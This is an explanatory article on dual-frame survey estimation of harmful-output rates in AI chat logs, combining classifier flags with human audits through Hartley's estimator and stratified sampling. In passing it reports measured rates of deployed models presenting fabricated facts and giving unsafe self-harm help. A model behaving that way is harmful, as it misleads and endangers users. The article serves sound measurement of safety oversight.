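# Dual-frame estimation of harmful-output rates from automated flags and human audits

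## The rate to be estimated, the flags and the human audits

Dual-frame estimation is a survey method for measuring one population with samples from two overlapping lists, called frames. Typically one frame is complete but expensive to sample, while the other is cheaper but omits part of the population. Lohr (2025), in *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources*, traces the theory to H. O. Hartley, who in 1962 was thinking of farm surveys in which a frame of land areas covered every farm at high cost and a list of farm operators covered some farms at lower cost.

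A company that runs an AI chat system has a similar problem. It keeps a log of conversations and wants to know what share of them contain a harmful output, but nobody can read the whole log. Automated classifiers, which are programs that assign a label or a risk score to text, can process every conversation and flag those that look harmful, but they miss some harmful conversations and flag some harmless ones. A human audit, in which a trained person reads a conversation and judges whether it is harmful, is far more accurate and far more expensive. So the company has two lists, the full log and the flagged conversations, and can audit only a limited number of conversations from them.

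### What the rate counts

The population is every conversation that the company logged in a stated period, such as a month. Each conversation has a harm label, which is "yes" if at least one of the system's outputs in it is harmful under a written definition. The harm rate is the share of the population whose label is "yes".

The rate depends heavily on the written definition, and a broader definition would give a higher rate for the same content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content that violates a given policy. The labels follow the policy in force on the day. When specialists review the false positives, they typically find borderline material, but they still count it as error because the metric has to match the policy's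 text.

The rate also depends on which conversations the log includes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured misbehaviour in ChatGPT using about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, employees, enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with a file attached. Their rates describe only the remaining conversations, as they acknowledge, and a larger sample from the same log would not cover the excluded ones.

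The rate also depends on whether we count harmful replies, conversations with at least one harmful reply, or users with at least one such conversation. Suppose 200,000 users have a total of one million conversations with five replies each, and 3,000 of those conversations, from 2,400 different users, contain a single harmful reply. The rate is then 0.06% by reply, 0.3% by conversation and 1.2% by user.

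Published figures show gaps of this kind. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of the users active in a week and 0.01% of messages. These are signs of distress in users, not harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental* converted the percentages to about 560,000 people and 1.8 million of 18 billion weekly messages. That is roughly three such messages per affected person, while the average user sends or receives more than twenty messages a week. The ratio of those two averages is the sevenfold gap between the rates. Sometimes the definition changes as well as the unit. OpenAI's figures on suicide were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the user figure includes only explicit indicators and the message figure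 also includes implicit ones, so the gap between them is not purely an effect of the unit.

Reports sometimes mix units. One passage in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the safety document for that model, describes a test of whether any response in a conversation violates policy, then defines the metric as a share of assistant messages. In other cases, the available data determine the unit. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how conversations with Anthropic's Claude might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Privacy restrictions limited the study to single transcripts, so it could report rates per conversation but not per user.

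### A million conversations

Take a provider that logs 1,000,000 conversations in a month. Its classifier flags 20,000 of them. The true labels, which the provider does not know, are these:

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 979,000 | 980,000 |
| All | 3,000 | 997,000 | 1,000,000 |

The harm rate in the example is 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%, which is realistic for a fairly common fault. In the GPT-5.4 traffic that Williams and colleagues measured, the model presented fabricated facts in 322.3 of every 100,000 assistant turns, or 0.32%. Many harms of interest are much rarer. Disallowed sexual content appeared in 110.2 turns per 100,000, and unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7.

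The classifier's recall is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, which is two thirds (2,000 of 3,000). Its precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, which is 10% (2,000 of 20,000). Its false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, which is about 1.8% (18,000 of 997,000). People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false, which is 90%. That share is much higher because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by more than 300 to one, so flagging even a small fraction of them produces many false flags.

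Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is poor. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate were run on a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and about 10,000 who are healthy. A stricter threshold would reduce the false positives but usually lower recall.

The provider can afford 10,000 human audits. The example simplifies by treating each audit as correct. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether responses in mental health conversations were desirable, their rate of agreement with one another ranged from 71% to 77%.

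### Two ways to get the wrong answer from flags

The quickest estimate is to count flags. It gives 20,000 in a million, or 2%, nearly seven times the true rate. The estimate also changes with the classifier. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of risk factors for psychological harm in chatbot responses, compared several classifiers. A simple linear model flagged at least one risk factor in 37.8% of responses, a language model acting as judge in 21.5%, and a cascade, in which a language model has to confirm flags from a classifier that uses less compute, in 14.9%.

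For rarer categories, the raw count can be meaningless. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to find abusive user turns. The hate list matched 0.010% of turns, but only 1.3% of the matches in a checked sample were genuine. The adjusted rate was 0.0002%, and the study treated the category as measurement noise and excluded it from its interpretation.

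A more careful provider would have people check the flags and count only the confirmed ones. If it audited all 20,000, it would confirm 2,000 and report a rate of 2,000 in a million, or 0.2%. This count excludes the false alarms, but it also omits the 1,000 harms that the classifier missed. The flagged conversations can't show how many were missed, because the audit would confirm the same 2,000 whether the rest of the log held a thousand more harms or fifty thousand. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* notes that it can estimate neither recall nor prevalence without a representative sample of all responses. Its annotators checked 100 flagged cases and estimated average precision at 76.3% for the cascade and 38.1% for the linear model.

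Auditing more flagged conversations does not correct the underestimate. With a budget of 10,000 audits, the provider could check a random half of the flagged conversations, find about 1,000 harms and put the confirmed rate at 0.2%, give or take 0.004 percentage points. That would still be a third below the true rate.

### A random sample of the log

Auditors have to read some of the unflagged conversations to learn about them. A sampling frame is the list from which a sample is drawn, and the obvious frame here is the list of all logged conversations, or log frame. In a simple random sample of 10,000, every possible set of 10,000 conversations is equally likely, so each conversation has a one-in-100 chance of selection. Each sampled conversation therefore represents 100 in the log. This number is its sampling weight, which equals one divided by its chance of selection. If auditors find 30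 harms in the sample, the estimate is 30 × 100 = 3,000 harms in the log, or 0.3%.

They will not find exactly 30 every time. Imagine repeating the whole exercise with fresh samples. Bias is the difference between the average of all those estimates and the true rate, and for a simple random sample with correct labels it is zero. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, which puts it back on the scale of the rate itself. For a sample of *n* conversations from a much larger log with harm rate *p*,

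standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.003 × 0.997/10,000) ≈ 0.00055,

or 0.055 percentage points. About 95% of samples will give an estimate within two standard errors of the truth, which here means between 0.19% and 0.41%.

That is a wide range for 10,000 audits. If the true rate fell by a third the next month, to 0.2%, the expected drop in a second sample of the same size would be only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, and chance alone could easily produce a drop that large. Halving the standard error takes four times as many audits. Rarer harms may not show up at all. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that with 100,000 samples a harm needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. With 10,000 samples it needs a rate of about 0.03%, and a harm as rare as the self-harm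 failures in GPT-5.4 traffic would be absent from roughly two samples in three.

The problem is that about 9,800 of the 10,000 audits fall on unflagged conversations and find only about 10 harms, while the 200 that happen to fall on flagged conversations find about 20. The flagged share of these harms, about 20 of 30, is a valid estimate of recall, but with so few harms its standard error is nearly 9 percentage points.

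Even so, a random sample needs far fewer audits than the flags do to estimate the rate equally well. A biased estimate can be compared with a noisy one by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. With a classifier that misses a third of the harms, auditing all 20,000 flags gives an estimate with no variance and a bias of 0.1 percentage points. A simple random sample has no bias, and its standard error falls to 0.1 points at about 3,000 audits, which gives it the same mean squared error.

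### Two meanings of "cheap"

It seems wasteful all the same to ignore the flags, which are cheap. But "cheap" can mean two things here.

Flags can make harms easier to find. An audit costs the same wherever the conversation comes from, but the provider needs about 10 audits to find one harm among flagged conversations, 333 in the log as a whole and 980 among unflagged conversations. Lohr gives the parallel example of statisticians, who are rare in the general population but common on the membership list of the International Statistical Institute. Anyone who wants a large sample of statisticians will start from that list, knowing that some never joined. Used this way, the flags form a second sampling frame, the flag frame. They determine which conversations auditors read, but a person still supplies every label. A poor classifier therefore wastes more audits and leaves more harms off the list,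 but it cannot cause a harmless conversation to be labeled harmful. The flag frame is an incomplete frame for the population of harms because it lacks 1,000 of the harmful conversations.

Or "cheap" can mean that the label itself costs little. The classifier has already said yes or no to a million conversations, and the provider could take those answers as the data. Now the flag is a measurement, and its mistakes pass straight into the estimate. Dobi and colleagues write the relation as

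measured rate = recall × harm rate + false positive rate × (1 − harm rate).

In the example, the sum is 0.2% + 1.8% = 2%, which equals the raw flag rate, and nine tenths of the flags are false alarms. With good estimates of recall and the false positive rate, one can solve the equation for the harm rate, but a larger sample of flags does not remove the error.

Pinterest's system separates sampling from labeling. Its safety models give each item a risk score that raises or lowers its chance of being sampled. Dobi and colleagues describe the score as "sampling only, never a label". A separate language model then labels the sampled items, at about 95% less than the cost of human review. Because these labels serve as the measurement, the company checks them against human labels.

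In other designs one flag serves as both a list and a label. Sharma and colleagues drew about 1.5 million Claude conversations at random and screened them with a small model, which passed 110,233 to a larger model to be rated for severity. The larger model found severe potential for distorting a user's sense of reality in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. The sample is so large that the standard error is only about 0.002 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels. The screener worked as a list for the conversations it passed on and as a label for the other 93%, which all counted as clean. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the screener discarded about 12% of those that the larger model rated as having a moderate or severe problem of some kind. One cannot correct the estimate by simply adding back 12%, because the test conversations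 came from a different source and the screener is designed to remove conversations with malicious users. In a check of 50 conversations, the larger model's ratings exactly matched a human labeller's in 74% of cases.

A provider with 10,000 human audits can use its flags only as a list to sample from and draw the rest of its audits from the log, but it cannot simply pool the results. Suppose it samples 5,000 conversations from each frame. It should expect about 500 harms from the flag frame and 15 from the log frame. The pooled rate would be 515 in 10,000, or 5.15%, which is about 17 times the true rate. It is too high because flagged conversations are overrepresented. An unflagged conversation had a 1 in 200 chance of selection, while a flagged one had that same chance and another of 1 in 4 through the flag list. Hartley's estimator weights the two samples so that flagged conversations do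 not count twice.

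## Hartley's estimator and the correction for conversations on both lists

Besides being cheap to use, Hartley's list of farm operators tended to include the largest farms, which differ from one another much more than small farms do. Lohr (2021) notes in *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world* that oversampling such a list makes the estimate more precise as well as cheaper. Oversampling flagged conversations improves precision but doesn't save money, because an audit costs the same on either list. The variance of a yes-or-no label within a group is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the group to which the label applies. In the running example, this is 0.09 among flagged conversations, 10% of which are harmful, and about 0.001 among unflagged ones.

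Lohr credits Hartley's four-page 1962 paper with stating the problem in statistical terms, finding the best way to combine the two samples, and working out how to divide a fixed budget between them.

### Three ways for two frames to overlap

In the 2025 review, Lohr describes three ways that two frames can overlap. Each frame may contain units that the other lacks, as in telephone surveys that sample both landline and cell numbers, since some people have only one kind of phone. One frame may lie inside the other, as Hartley's list of farms lay inside the area frame. Or the two frames may cover exactly the same units.

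Every flagged conversation is also in the log, so the two frames are nested and divide the population into two domains. The overlap domain is the 20,000 flagged conversations, which auditors can sample from either frame, and the unflagged domain is the other 980,000, which they can sample only from the log. Hartley's general formula also has a term for conversations on the flag frame alone, which drops out here because there are none.

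### Counting each flagged harm once

Suppose the provider spends 9,000 of its 10,000 audits on a simple random sample of the log and 1,000 on a simple random sample of the flags. An audit in the log sample represents 1,000,000/9,000 ≈ 111.1 conversations, and one in the flag sample represents 20,000/1,000 = 20. On average, the auditors will find the following:

| | Harms found | Weight | Estimated harms |
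|---|---|---|---|
| Log sample, unflagged | 9 | 111.1 | 1,000 |
| Log sample, flagged | 18 | 111.1 | 2,000 |
| Flag sample | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

The last column adds up to 5,000 harms, but the log contains 3,000. Although each weight is correct for its own sample, the last two rows estimate the same 2,000 flagged harms, so the sum counts them twice.

Hartley took part of the overlap total from each sample. *Multiple Frame Surveys*, Ricottone's reading notes on the paper, explains that each unit in the overlap counts for a fraction *p* when it comes from one frame and *q* when it comes from the other, with *p* + *q* = 1. Here the fraction is the overlap weight θ for the log sample and 1 − θ for the flag sample.

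The estimator takes three steps. First, use the log sample to estimate the number of unflagged harms, and call the result *U*. Next, estimate the number of flagged harms twice, once from the log sample (*F*<sub>A</sub>) and once from the flag sample (*F*<sub>B</sub>). Then combine them:

estimated harms = *U* + θ*F*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − θ)*F*<sub>B</sub>.

Dividing the estimated total by the million conversations in the log gives the harm rate. With θ = 0.5, the estimated total averages 1,000 + 0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 3,000. Any other θ fixed in advance gives the same average, because *F*<sub>A</sub> and *F*<sub>B</sub> both average 2,000 and their weights add up to one. The choice of θ therefore affects the variance but not the bias.

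About 180 of the 9,000 log audits fall on flagged conversations, and each of those has a 5% chance of also being in the flag sample, so the provider should expect about nine conversations to appear in both samples. It does not need to find these duplicates. Saegusa (2018) explains in *Large Sample Theory for Merged Data from Multiple Sources* that each sample contributes a separate sum, so one needs to know only whether a sampled unit is also on the other list. This helps a lot in surveys of people, where misspelled names and privacy rules make it hard to match records. A company can match conversations by their identifiers, but it should still leave both copies in the data. According to the documentation of *multiframe*, an R function for such surveys, a unit should likewise appear each time it was sampled.

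### Choosing the overlap weight

The best θ is the one that minimizes the variance of the estimate. Because the provider draws the two samples independently, their variances add:

variance = Var(*U*) + θ²Var(*F*<sub>A</sub>) + 2θCov(*U*, *F*<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − θ)²Var(*F*<sub>B</sub>).

The covariance, Cov(*U*, *F*<sub>A</sub>), measures whether log samples that overestimate unflagged harms also tend to overestimate flagged ones. It appears because *U* and *F*<sub>A</sub> come from the same 9,000 audits. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

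θ = [Var(*F*<sub>B</sub>) − Cov(*U*, *F*<sub>A</sub>)] / [Var(*F*<sub>A</sub>) + Var(*F*<sub>B</sub>)].

Without the covariance, this would be the usual rule for averaging two independent estimates, which gives the noisier one less weight, so a larger variance in the flag sample's estimate would shift weight to the log sample. A positive covariance lowers θ because the log sample's errors in the two domains tend to go in the same direction, and giving it more weight in the overlap would compound them. If the covariance is negative, the errors tend to partly cancel, and θ rises.

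Hartley's general formula, as Lohr gives it, has one more term in the numerator, the covariance within the second sample between the estimate for units only on the second frame and the estimate for the overlap. A positive value raises θ for the same reason that a positive covariance in the first sample lowers it. With flags, the term is zero because no conversation is only on the flag frame.

Under simple random sampling, the variance of an estimated count is the square of the frame's size times *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share of the frame being counted. Ignoring a small reduction that comes from never drawing the same conversation twice within a sample, the quantities in the example are:

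- Var(*U*) = 1,000,000² × 0.001 × 0.999/9,000 ≈ 111,000
- Var(*F*<sub>A</sub>) = 1,000,000² × 0.002 × 0.998/9,000 ≈ 221,800
- Var(*F*<sub>B</sub>) = 20,000² × 0.1 × 0.9/1,000 = 36,000
- Cov(*U*, *F*<sub>A</sub>) = −1,000,000² × 0.001 × 0.002/9,000 ≈ −220

The covariance is slightly negative because an audited conversation cannot be both a flagged harm and an unflagged one. The best overlap weight is (36,000 + 220)/(221,800 + 36,000) ≈ 0.14, so the log sample's estimate of the overlap total gets about a seventh of the weight. The variance of the whole estimate is about 141,900, which gives a standard error of 377 harms, or 0.038 percentage points for the rate.

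A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations from the log had a standard error of 0.055 points. Reducing that to 0.038 would take about 21,000 audits, so the flags roughly halve the number of audits needed for that precision. Lohr notes that Hartley's method gains most when the second frame covers much of the population or costs much less to sample. Flags meet neither condition, since they cover 2% of conversations and each audit costs the same, but they help because that 2% contains two thirds of the harms.

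The estimate of θ does not have to be exact. Any value between 0 and 0.28 gives a standard error within 2% of the minimum, because 78% of the variance comes from *U*, which does not depend on θ. The estimate of *U* is based on about nine harms, each of which represents 111.

The division of audits between the frames matters more. With 5,000 in each sample, the best θ falls to 0.02 and the standard error rises to 0.045 points. The extra 4,000 audits of flagged conversations improve an estimate that was already fairly good, but they are taken from the log sample, which is needed to find the harms that the flags missed.

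### Using the known number of flags

The provider knows that exactly 20,000 conversations were flagged, but the calculation so far has not used this number. The log sample should contain about 180 flagged conversations, though the count will vary by about 13 from sample to sample. If the sample happens to contain 200, the excess will tend to make *F*<sub>A</sub> too high. The provider can use the known total to correct for this.

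Poststratification does so by estimating a harm rate within each domain and multiplying it by the domain's true size:

estimated harms = 980,000 × *u* + 20,000 × [θ*f*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − θ)*f*<sub>B</sub>].

Here *u* is the harmful share of the unflagged audits, and *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> are the harmful shares of the flagged audits in the two samples. Both groups of flagged audits are random samples of the same 20,000 conversations, so each audit should count equally. The best θ is therefore 180/1,180, or about 0.15, which is equivalent to pooling the two groups. The provider expects to find 118 harms in the 1,180 flagged audits (10%) and 9 in the 8,820 unflagged audits. The estimate is 20,000 × 118/1,180 + 980,000 × 9/8,820 = 3,000.

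Poststratification cuts the variance of the log sample's overlap estimate by about a tenth, from 221,800 to 200,000. But the flag sample already supplies most of the overlap estimate, so the total standard error is still 0.038 points after rounding. The pooled version is worth using mainly because it is easy to explain and does not require estimating θ from the harm labels.

According to Ricottone's notes, Hartley worked out the cases of both known and unknown domain sizes. When the sizes are unknown, the variance also depends on how far apart the domain averages are. Poststratification needs enough audits in each domain. Ranalli, Arcos and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration estimation in dual frame surveys*, warn that domain rates of this kind can introduce bias in small samples. A sample of 180 flagged conversations is ample, but if the classifier had flagged only 1,000 conversations in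 the month, the log sample would contain about nine of them.

### Other corrections for the overlap

Later statisticians proposed other ways of weighting the overlap, mostly to avoid computing a separate θ for every question in a survey. The table applies several of them to the example. The middle columns give the weight of a flagged audit from each sample. Unflagged audits have a weight of 111.1 under every method.

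| Correction | θ | Flagged audit, log sample | Flagged audit, flag sample | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, keeping the flag sample | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.038 |
| Screening, keeping the log sample | 1 | 111.1 | 0 | 0.058 |
| Multiplicity | 0.5 | 55.6 | 10 | 0.042 |
| Single-frame | 0.15 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 0.038 |
| Hartley's optimum | 0.14 | 15.6 | 17.2 | 0.038 |

A screening estimator uses only one sample for the overlap. The provider would normally keep the flag sample and discard the 180 flagged audits from the log. Keeping the log sample instead would discard all 1,000 audits of the flag frame and give a slightly worse estimate than a plain random sample of 10,000.

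Screening makes more sense before the expensive work begins. Lohr describes how the 1997 National Survey of America's Families used screening to study low-income households. Telephone interviews were cheap, but about a fifth of families in poverty had no phone. The survey also visited homes in an area sample, asked whether they had a phone, and gave the long interview only to those without one. These households supplied only 1,488 of the 44,461 interviews, but including them raised the estimated share of children living below twice the poverty threshold by about 3.6 percentage points. A provider can screen even more easily, because it knows before sampling which conversations the classifier flagged. If it draws its log sample only from unflagged conversations, the design becomes a stratified sample.

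Single-frame weights treat all the audits as one sample. Graham Kalton and Dallas Anderson's version, from 1986, weights each unit by one divided by its expected number of selections. For a flagged conversation, that number is 0.009 from the log sample plus 0.05 from the flag sample, so the weight is 1/0.059 ≈ 16.9. Michael Bankier's version, from the same year, removes duplicates and divides by the probability of being selected at least once, which is 1 − 0.991 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0585, so the weight is about 17.1. Both methods require each unit's selection probabilities under both designs, even if the unit came from only one of them. These probabilities can be hard to get when two agencies run separate surveys, but a provider that draws both samples already has them. With simple random samples, Kalton and Anderson's weights are almost as good as the optimum in the example and don't depend on the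 harm labels.

Fulvia Mecatti's 2007 multiplicity estimator needs much less information. It divides a unit's ordinary weight by the number of frames that contain it, which is two for a flagged conversation. Singh and Mecatti, in *Generalized Multiplicity-Adjusted Horvitz-Thompson Estimation as a Unified Approach to Multiple Frame*, give the example of a survey using lists from three homeless shelters, in which a person might say how many shelters they had used but not which ones. However, the method ignores how thoroughly each frame was sampled. In the audit example, it gives the overlap estimate from 180 audits the same weight as the one from 1,000.

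Singh and Mecatti compared the estimators in 96 simulated scenarios with three frames. The median relative error was 22.9% for the multiplicity estimator, 20.3% for Kalton and Anderson's and 20.7% for Bankier's. The multiplicity estimator did no worse than the others when every unit had at least a 1% chance of selection, but it did worse as smaller chances became common. The simulated populations had at most 120 units, so these percentages are a poor guide to the errors for a log of a million conversations. The effect of small selection chances is still relevant, because each conversation has a 0.9% chance of entering the log sample.

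Chris Skinner and J. N. K. Rao's 1996 pseudo-maximum-likelihood estimator adapts an earlier method of Wayne Fuller and Leon Burmeister. It is meant for complex samples, such as those that draw whole households or neighbourhoods. It uses the value of θ that best estimates the size of the overlap, rather than one suited to a particular variable, so the same weights apply to every variable. A provider already knows that size. With simple random samples and known domain sizes, the method gives the pooled estimate described above.

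Audits in a complex sample can partly repeat one another, so the usual adjustment when pooling replaces each sample's size with its effective size, the size of an equally precise simple random sample. If the log sample selected users rather than individual conversations, its 180 flagged audits might have an effective size of only 90, and θ would be 90/1,090, or 0.08. The calculation here should use only the flagged audits. Lohr writes the formula with the sizes of the whole samples, which works when the frames are about equally large. With 9,000 and 1,000 audits, that formula would set θ at 0.9 and raise the standard error to 0.054 points.

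Calibration is the most general of these corrections. It starts from any of the weights above and changes them as little as possible so that the weighted sample matches known totals. Ranalli and colleagues show that when the only known totals are the domain sizes, the result is the poststratified estimator, however one measures the changes. A provider could add other totals, such as the number of conversations in each language or the sum of the classifier's risk scores over the whole log. The variance then depends on how well those variables predict the harm labels. This limits the benefit here, because most of the variance comes from harms that the classifier missed, and its scores may not predict those well.

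### Why one θ does not suit every harm

A provider usually wants several harm rates, such as separate rates for harassment, dangerous advice and sexual content. The best θ in Hartley's estimator differs among these rates because their variances differ. Suppose that one category accounts for half of the 20,000 flagged conversations and another for only 20. With the same audits, the best θ is about 0.08 for the common category and 0.15 for the rare one. The flag sample is especially precise for the common category because 1,000 audits are enough to estimate the number of harmful conversations among those flagged with a small relative error, whereas the log sample contains few of these conversations.

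Using a separate θ for each category gives the same audit several weights. The estimated rates for two mutually exclusive categories will then generally not sum to the estimated rate for both together. A single θ for all categories seems better, since the loss from a slightly wrong θ is small in the example.

The formula can also give a θ below 0 or above 1 if the provider samples users and audits all their conversations, though not with simple random samples of nested frames and a yes-or-no label. Users who provoke harmful outputs that the classifier catches may also provoke harmful outputs that it misses, so a sample with too many such users overestimates both *U* and *F*<sub>A</sub>. With the variances in the example, a correlation above about 0.23 between those estimates would make the best θ negative.

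If the log sample gives a much higher estimate of flagged harms than the flag sample does, it probably includes too many of these users, and its estimate of unflagged harms is probably too high as well. A negative θ corrects for this by subtracting part of an estimate from the total. Lohr gives a similar example with a sample of households and a complete list of children who receive food assistance at school. She generally advises against the adjustment, which depends on how accurately the covariance is estimated and can give individual audits negative weights.

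θ is most likely to exceed 1 when each frame contains units that the other lacks. A strong positive covariance within the second sample can then make it better to give the first sample's estimate for the overlap a weight above 1.

### Estimating the standard error

The calculations above used the true numbers of harms, which the provider does not know, so it has to estimate the variance from its audits. This is straightforward for simple random samples. In the log sample, the provider scores each unflagged harm as 1, each flagged harm as θ and everything else as 0. In the flag sample, it scores each harm as 1 − θ and everything else as 0. For each sample, it then multiplies the variance of the scores by the square of the frame's size and divides by the number of audits. The sum of the two results is the variance of the estimated number of harms. With the expected findings, the log sample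 contributes about 115,300 and the flag sample 26,600, which again gives a standard error of 377 harms.

Poststratified and calibrated estimates need another method, because their weights also vary from sample to sample. Linearization replaces the estimator with a simpler approximation whose variance has a known formula. Ranalli and colleagues do this by replacing each label with its residual, the part that the known totals don't explain. The jackknife leaves out one audit at a time, recomputes the estimate and measures how much the results vary. It does this separately for the two samples and adds the variances. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the audits with replacement and recomputes the estimate each time. Lohr notes that standard survey software can run the jackknife and bootstrap on a combined file if it treats the two samples as separate strata.

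None of these methods can do much to correct for a log sample that happens to contain too few harms. The sample should contain about nine unflagged harms, but in roughly one month in 50 it will contain three or fewer. With three, and the expected numbers of flagged harms, the estimate would be 0.23% with a standard error of 0.026 percentage points. Two standard errors above the estimate is about 0.29%, still below the true rate of 0.3%. The interval misses the true rate because a sample with too few harms leads to underestimates of both the rate and the variance. A provider that reports very low rates should use an interval designed for small counts, at least for the unflagged domain.

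### What the estimator requires of logs and flags

Hartley's estimator is unbiased, and these variance formulas hold, only under certain conditions. Lohr lists five assumptions.

1. *The two frames together cover the target population.* Since the flags lie inside the log, the log has to contain every conversation that the rate is supposed to describe. The flag list also has to cover the same period as the log.

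2. *The provider selects the two samples independently.* It should draw each sample without regard to the other. An engineer might be tempted to save audits by removing conversations from the flag list once they have appeared in the log sample, but that would make the second sample depend on the first. If a conversation comes up twice, the provider can reuse the label and enter it in both samples.

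3. *The domain of every sampled unit is known.* For each audit in the log sample, the provider has to know whether the conversation was on the flag list. This means recording the flag itself, because a classifier that the company has since retrained may give a different answer. If a flagged conversation passes for unflagged, it keeps a weight of 111.1 when it should have about 16.

4. *The log sample gives unbiased estimates for both domains.* Auditors have to judge a random sample correctly and complete all of it. If they skip long conversations or languages they can't read, and those conversations are more often harmful, the estimate will be too low. When audits are missing, Lohr suggests reweighting each sample for its own gaps before combining the two, so that the repair of one sample does not distort the other.

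5. *The flag sample gives an unbiased estimate for the overlap.* This requires the same care, and also the same standard of judgement as in the log sample. Auditors who know that a conversation was flagged may be readier to call it harmful. Mixing the two samples and hiding the flags would guard against this.

The fifth assumption is especially important because the flag sample supplies most of the overlap estimate. Lohr gives a formula for how much bias the second sample can have before including it makes the estimate worse. Suppose a cheap but biased method labels all 20,000 flagged conversations, and the provider uses only those labels for the overlap. The log sample's 180 flagged audits estimate the harmful share with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the cheap labels are off by more than that, for example by putting the share at 13% when it is really 10%, the provider would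 get a smaller mean squared error by using only the 180 audits.

Comparing the two overlap estimates partly tests the five assumptions. If they all hold, flagged conversations should be harmful about equally often in both samples. But with 180 and 1,000 audits, the difference has a standard error of 2.4 points, so only a gap of about 5 points or more would stand out. The comparison also cannot detect a bias that affects both samples equally, such as a misunderstanding of the harm definition that all the auditors share. A provider that screens flagged conversations out of its log sample cannot make this comparison, because it has only one estimate for the overlap.

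## How dual-frame sampling compares with stratified sampling of the logs

Telephone surveys need an overlap correction because interviewers often don't know which kinds of phone a household has until they ask. An AI provider whose log records every flag can instead sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately, so no conversation is sampled twice.

Lohr states that screening of this kind is the optimal design when overlap membership is known before sampling. For the National Survey of America's Families, Lohr notes, Joseph Waksberg's team divided its resources between the two samples with the formulas of stratified sampling. The provider's estimate would be

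estimated harms = 980,000 × *u* + 20,000 × *f*,

where *u* and *f* are the harmful shares of the unflagged and flagged audits.

A provider with complete logs doesn't need Hartley's estimator. Stratified sampling of the logs is optimal, but the dual-frame estimate is almost the same as the stratified one.

### The same formula, with group sizes partly left to chance

Take the poststratified dual-frame estimator, which multiplies the harm rate in each domain by the domain's known size. Suppose the log sample has *n*<sub>A</sub> audits, of which *m* happen to be flagged and *a* of those are harmful. The flag sample has *n*<sub>B</sub> audits, of which *b* are harmful. The two estimates of the harmful share of flags are *a*/*m* and *b*/*n*<sub>B</sub>, and the best overlap weight is θ = *m*/(*m* + *n*<sub>B</sub>). Substituting gives

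θ(*a*/*m*) + (1 − θ)(*b*/*n*<sub>B</sub>) = (*a* + *b*)/(*m* + *n*<sub>B</sub>).

The right-hand side is *f*, the harmful share of all the flagged audits combined. The estimator is therefore the stratified estimator with *n*<sub>B</sub> + *m* flagged audits and *n*<sub>A</sub> − *m* unflagged ones.

The only real difference is that *m* depends on the draw. With 9,000 log audits and 1,000 flag audits, the flagged group usually has between 1,150 and 1,210 audits. For a given *m* the variance is

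*N*<sub>U</sub>²*S*<sub>U</sub>²/(*n*<sub>A</sub> − *m*) + *N*<sub>F</sub>²*S*<sub>F</sub>²/(*n*<sub>B</sub> + *m*),

where *N* is the size of a group, *S* is the standard deviation of the harm label within it, and the subscripts stand for unflagged and flagged. Averaging over the possible values of *m* raises the variance by about 4, on a total of about 141,500. The dual-frame design also wastes about nine audits on conversations that come up in both samples. Neither loss matters.

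### Neyman allocation

In a stratified sample, the provider decides how many of its 10,000 audits go to flagged outputs and how many go to unflagged ones. Jerzy Neyman published the standard rule for this choice in 1934.

Each group contributes *N*²*S*²/*n* to the variance, and one more audit in a group reduces that contribution by about *N*²*S*²/*n*². Moving audits to the group with the larger reduction lowers the total variance until the two reductions are equal. This happens when *NS*/*n* is the same in both groups, so each group should get audits in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. The variance is then (*N*<sub>F</sub>*S*<sub>F</sub> + *N*<sub>U</sub>*S*<sub>U</sub>)²/*n*, where *n* is now the total number of audits.

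In the example, 10% of the flagged conversations are harmful, so *S*<sub>F</sub> = √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. About 0.102% of the unflagged conversations are harmful, so *S*<sub>U</sub> ≈ 0.0319.

- Flagged: 20,000 × 0.3 = 6,000
- Unflagged: 980,000 × 0.0319 ≈ 31,290

The flagged group makes up 2% of the log, but its share of the audits is 6,000/37,290, or 16.1%. The provider should audit about 1,610 flagged conversations and 8,390 unflagged ones. Most of the audits still go to unflagged conversations because there are so many of them.

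| Design, 10,000 audits | Flagged audits | Unflagged audits | Standard error (points) | Random audits needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of the log | about 200 | about 9,800 | 0.055 | 10,000 |
| The same, poststratified on the flag | about 200 | about 9,800 | 0.053 | 10,700 |
| Dual-frame, 9,000 log and 1,000 flag | about 1,180 | about 8,820 | 0.038 | 21,000 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 1,610 | 8,390 | 0.037 | 21,500 |

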